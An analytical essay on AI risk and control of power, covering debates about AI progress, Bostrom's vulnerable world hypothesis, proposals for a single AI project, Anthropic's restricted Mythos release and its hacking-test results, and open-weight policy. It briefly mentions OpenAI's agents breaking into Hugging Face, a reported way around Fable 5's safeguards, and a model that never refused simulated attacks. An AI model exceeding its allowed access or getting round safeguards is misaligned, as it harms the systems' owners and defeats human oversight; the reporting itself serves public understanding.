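So the accusation is weakest in its most specific form. The companies often ask for regulation in general and then resist particular laws, which suggests that they prefer rules they can write themselves, such as the voluntary White House Accord. By September 2026, leading figures in the industry were calling for slower innovation, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026). A general slowdown would reduce the leading companies' sales but could also protect their lead, so these calls don't settle what the companies want.

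There is some evidence against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about those harms. But legislators have limited time, and a committee that spends its year on superintelligence may not get to cloud monopolies.

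A company's motives don't determine whether its warning is true. Much of the evidence of danger comes from people who don't profit from it, such as the government testers at AISI and CAISI, and OpenAI gained nothing from admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the fact that a company may profit from its warnings is a good reason to discount claims that only it can verify. For example, a statement to investors that AI is dramatically speeding up a company's research both warns of danger and promotes the company.

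### Doubts about speed and scale

Williams divides the view that sceptics oppose into three predictions: AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then transform the world within years. Each prediction combines a claim about AI's direction with a claim about speed and scale. In Williams's judgment, the best objections show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than the enthusiasts expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

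Williams is sceptical partly because changes this large and fast are extremely rare, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually good evidence. Williams doesn't think this or any other objection is decisive, and concludes that governments have to allow for the possibility that the enthusiasts are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor now expect rapid progress in AI's abilities, and the dispute over AI research is mostly about how much faster it is going. But for oversight, the speed of progress matters almost as much as its direction. If social change is as slow as Kapoor and colleagues expect, regulators may have time to learn from accidents with AI in hospitals and offices, as they did with aircraft. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, AI might change beyond recognition before a new agency set up to oversee it has hired its staff.

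Many worries about control don't depend on whether the doubters are right. If models never improved again, a few companies would still own most of the chips and keep their internal work secret. Cheap misuse on a large scale needs only moderate ability, which models already have in hacking. A company could outgrow its government only with a long lead in very fast research. Rule by a tiny group would need the most capable AI, because it would have to do reliably what soldiers, officials and workers do now. The table shows what would be left of each claim if each objection, taken separately, were correct.

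| Claim | AI is less able than claimed | Society changes slowly | AI can't soon automate AI research | Warnings are self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies own most of the chips and lead the market | Survives, with less at stake | Survives | Survives | Survives, and deserves more attention |
| Outsiders can't see what the companies do internally | Survives, with less to hide | Survives | Survives | Survives, and deserves more attention |
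| Nobody can recall published weights | Survives, but matters less | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Criminals can misuse AI cheaply and on a large scale | Fails, except in hacking, where the evidence already exists | Survives, since criminals need nobody's approval | Survives | Survives on independent evidence |
| AI changes faster than regulators can learn | Mostly fails | Weaker for hospitals and offices, but not for hacking | Weaker | Needs independent evidence |
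| Governments stop depending on their citizens' work | Fails | Decades away | Probably later | Needs independent evidence |
| One company gets far enough ahead to overpower a state | Fails | Less likely, since armies adopt AI slowly | Unlikely soon | Needs independent evidence |
| A tiny group rules without anyone's help | Fails | Decades away | Unlikely soon | Needs independent evidence |

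## Would central control of AI reduce the danger or add to it?

If an AI system could help almost anyone kill thousands of people, letting everyone use it would be reckless. Restricting access would reduce that danger but increase another, because a single government or company that kept the system to itself would be too powerful for anyone else to stand up to.

Some rough numbers show how quickly the danger of wide access grows. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, and *N* people can get hold of it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them uses it is

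1 − 0.999999^*N*

The chance of abuse is 0.1% if a thousand people have the weapon and 63% if a million do. If a single body controlled the weapon and had a 5% chance of abusing it, abuse would be more likely under wide access once more than about 51,000 people had it.

Both probabilities are invented, and the harms differ too. A lone attacker might destroy a city, while a body that nobody could resist might rule for generations. Much of the disagreement about central control is over how much harm one person could do with AI and how far to trust whoever would be in charge.

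### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have tried to ban nuclear physics, but curious students would have worked out the method and scientists abroad would have rediscovered it. Nor could governments have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

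The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
2. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
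3. People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom argues that milder remedies don't go far enough. Censorship only delays a discovery, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps surprisingly little. If a billion people had the weapon in the calculation above, halving the share who would use it would still leave an attack almost certain. Allowing for uncertainty about how destructive the weapon would be, Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

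That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would be necessary because attackers could operate from any country that refused to watch its citizens. A single dominant superpower could also impose the system on everyone else. Governments might have to build it in advance, since a dangerous discovery could leave them only days or hours to react.

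Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers no overall judgement for or against mass surveillance or world government. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government would be a single point of failure. One safeguard he suggests is a system that works only when several independent parties give permission.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too much on governance. Even if Bostrom is right that some technologies would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, AI may not be one of them. Nothing criminals have done with AI so far comes close to Bostrom's definition of devastation, so his hypothesis is more a reason to watch for AI that would let them cause it than to build a system of universal surveillance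 now.

### Proposals for a single AI project

Others want central control over who builds AI, which would be much less intrusive than watching everyone who might use it. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level general abilities.

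The proposed consortium is meant to end the race to build advanced AI, while the proposed national programme is meant to win it. An American project would leave Chinese developers free to carry on, and might persuade their government to start a project of its own. An international project would need every major power to accept inspections. The Baruch Plan failed to secure that agreement for nuclear weapons when only one country had them.

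A single project would have fewer buildings to guard, and with no rival close behind, it could spend longer on testing. But nobody outside it would have a comparable model to check its work against, and a thief or disloyal director could do far more damage than at any company today.

A commenter on *Falling AI costs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests spreading power within a single state project, modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. A government can't easily use those weapons to blackmail its own citizens because too many people in the chain of command would have to go along with it. This safeguard works only while those people can refuse, and an AI project could replace many of them with its own systems. The law would therefore have to keep humans in those jobs even when AI could do them better.

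### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, think these plans start from the wrong policy: nonproliferation, or limiting how many people can get a dangerous capability. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify restricting what companies may release.

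Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium that would make nonproliferation enforceable. A government determined to stop an AI ability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research and the movement of researchers. Each new digital technology with dangerous uses could then justify further powers.

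"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful models, creates single points of failure and concentrates power. If a country's main defence is that few people have good models, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it. The country's hospitals and power grids would then be unprepared for the danger.

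Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in society's resilience to misuse than centralise control of AI. Their main example is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. These tools have been far faster than people for years and anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited more than attackers because they know their own systems better.

That comparison slightly understates how new AI is. The older tools often only make a program crash, and an expert then has to turn the crash into an attack. The latest models can cause the crash and also build the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan do expect a rough transition, and recall that teenagers could once knock major websites offline. They also concede that resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government isn't good at. Resilience is the better long-term plan, but it won't protect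 anyone until it is funded.

The two sides are closer on biology. Kapoor and Narayanan want DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Bostrom wants a few closely monitored companies to make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Both proposals control a physical step that an attacker would need, whichever AI model the attacker used.

### Gatekeepers, and models nobody can recall

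Advocates of openness also worry about what control does to the people who have it. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could quietly make its model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing model, but backed down after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make, and that a company that controls access to the most advanced models can start to see itself as the technology's governor.

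Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and doesn't want openness at all costs. Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and private funding, where scientists could work with frontier models without joining a secretive company. Someone would still have to decide who gets access, but a body with many funders and published rules would be easier to challenge than a company.

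The usual reply is that publishing a model is permanent, as AISI stresses. Anthropic could reverse its policy when researchers complained, but a developer can't undo an open release it regrets. When the danger is uncertain, it makes sense to err towards restriction, because restrictions can be lifted later.

However, concentrated power may also be hard to reverse. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration includes the power to prevent anyone from undoing it. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports a short restriction with a known end much more than permanent control by one body.

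### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic tried a short restriction in April 2026. It decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models.

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. So most of the companies that got the first chance to protect themselves already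 had large security teams, although billions of people use their software.

Others caught up at very different speeds.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | – |
| By 13 May | GPT-5.5, a comparable model, is on general sale | 5 weeks |
| July | Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, is still far behind in hacking tests | 3 months |
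| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches the newer Mythos 5 | 7 months |

Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI's model was generally available. GPT-5.5 didn't quite match Mythos in every test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. OpenAI kept the weights private, so it could still control who used the model.

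The open-weight models took longer. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a set of hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Its successor closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks.

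*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of these networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack cost about $42, and the model never refused. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model broke into the hardest one, so a well-defended company may still be safe from both.

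Withholding Mythos therefore kept that level of ability away from ordinary customers for a few weeks and out of freely downloadable models for about seven months.

### What defenders did with the time

By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company expects the true number to be higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

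Fixing the flaws was much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain in their spare time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that by 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

In November the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public records. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 37,966 possible flaws and only 217 fixes. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws and 15 fixes to the records. The records probably miss some fixes, because projects can fix a flaw without announcing it.

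Many of the reports were also wrong or unimportant. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 weren't security flaws and 6 were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

Companies that could pay engineers were much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than the public records show for all the open-source projects combined in seven months. Other companies used a publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

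VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it could trace to Anthropic, and concluded that the company exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the number could also be low because Anthropic's project succeeded, since its aim was to find flaws before attackers did.

#### Was seven months enough?

A maintainer needs about two weeks to fix a serious flaw, and users then have to install the fix. The credit-rating company Moody's found that even flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch. The two steps together take about three and a half months, so a seven-month delay is long enough if someone finds and checks the flaw in the first three and a half months.

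On 8 October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had manually reviewed about 6,000, so most were still waiting for review. If those reviews took six months, the other 23,000 would take almost two years at the same pace. Delaying Mythos's release for longer wouldn't clear the backlog, because the model was finding possible flaws much faster than people could check and fix them. Paying more people to do that work, or building AI tools that do it reliably, would help more than another few months of delay.

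The seven months also gave protection against only one generation of models. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would almost triple in seven months. By the time an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, OpenAI had models that could break into the network that both had failed to breach.

Anthropic now offers security professionals three levels of access, depending on their work. In one test, the lowest level blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks and the middle one blocked none. This could extend the benefits of restricting access, since many more defenders get the newest models while people Anthropic hasn't vetted still face the full filters. But it also means Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, which is what worries Konwinski.

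### Washington and open weights

According to Mozilla, the United States debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The decision continued existing policy. A 2024 Commerce Department report had recommended monitoring open weights without restricting them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had encouraged companies to release them.

A ban would be difficult in practice because many of the models come from other countries. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of them. An American ban on publishing would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban on using such models would mostly affect companies that obey the law.

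A broad ban on publishing model weights therefore seems to do more harm than good while Chinese developers keep publishing theirs. A narrower rule could require developers to test a model for specific dangers before publishing its weights, and to delay publication if it fails. American developers would have to follow the rule, but it would work for the most capable open models only if China adopted something similar.

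### Anthropic and the Department of War

Governments can control closed models much more easily than open ones. In June, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

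Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic understood the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If so, the order banning foreign access shows the main advantage of closed models, since no government could have withdrawn access to published weights. But the government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger justified it.

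In an earlier, separate dispute, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models*. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported that the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the label as a worrying example of government control over AI, and Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot.

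The department had a reasonable point. In a democracy, elected politicians usually decide how the armed forces fight, and a company that sets its own limits on military use is acting as the kind of governor Konwinski objects to. But the uses Anthropic refused would also help a ruler govern without people's consent. Existing law may not forbid all of these uses, because legislators wrote much of it when surveillance and killing required many people.

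In a single state project, this dispute might never have become public. Anthropic could refuse because it was separate from the government, and the public found out because the two sides disagreed. An employee of a government laboratory could resign or complain to a superior, but couldn't withhold the model. Anthropic's refusal was still a weak check, because the department also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

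### Where control, delay and resilience would work

For hacking, the most workable plan is a delay of some months, with most of the money and effort spent on fixing flaws faster. Permanent control is unrealistic because a company can't make its model much better at programming without also making it better at finding flaws. AISI sees hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

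Using AI to break encryption is harder to deal with. In December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude for this, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such work. A delay is sensible but unlikely to last long enough, because open-weight models follow the leading models within months and the US government has given itself until 2035 to move its systems to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Governments and banks would have to start replacing vulnerable encryption before anyone publishes a way to break it.

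Control looks more promising for biological weapons, because an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as advice. Governments can require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and developers can withhold the most dangerous knowledge for longer, since vaccines take much longer to develop than software updates. If AI made the physical steps easy too, this approach would fail, and Bostrom's argument for much more intrusive policing would become harder to reject.

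It is too late to prevent everyday fraud and fake videos by controlling or delaying AI models, because people have already downloaded models that are good enough for both. Banks can still check unusual payments, and websites can verify who is posting, whichever model a criminal uses.

Surveillance and autonomous weapons need a different kind of control, because the main danger comes from whoever is already in power. Reserving the best models for the government would increase that danger. Congress could instead limit these uses by law and have courts and independent inspectors enforce the limits. The limits would apply whether the government got its models from any company or built its own.
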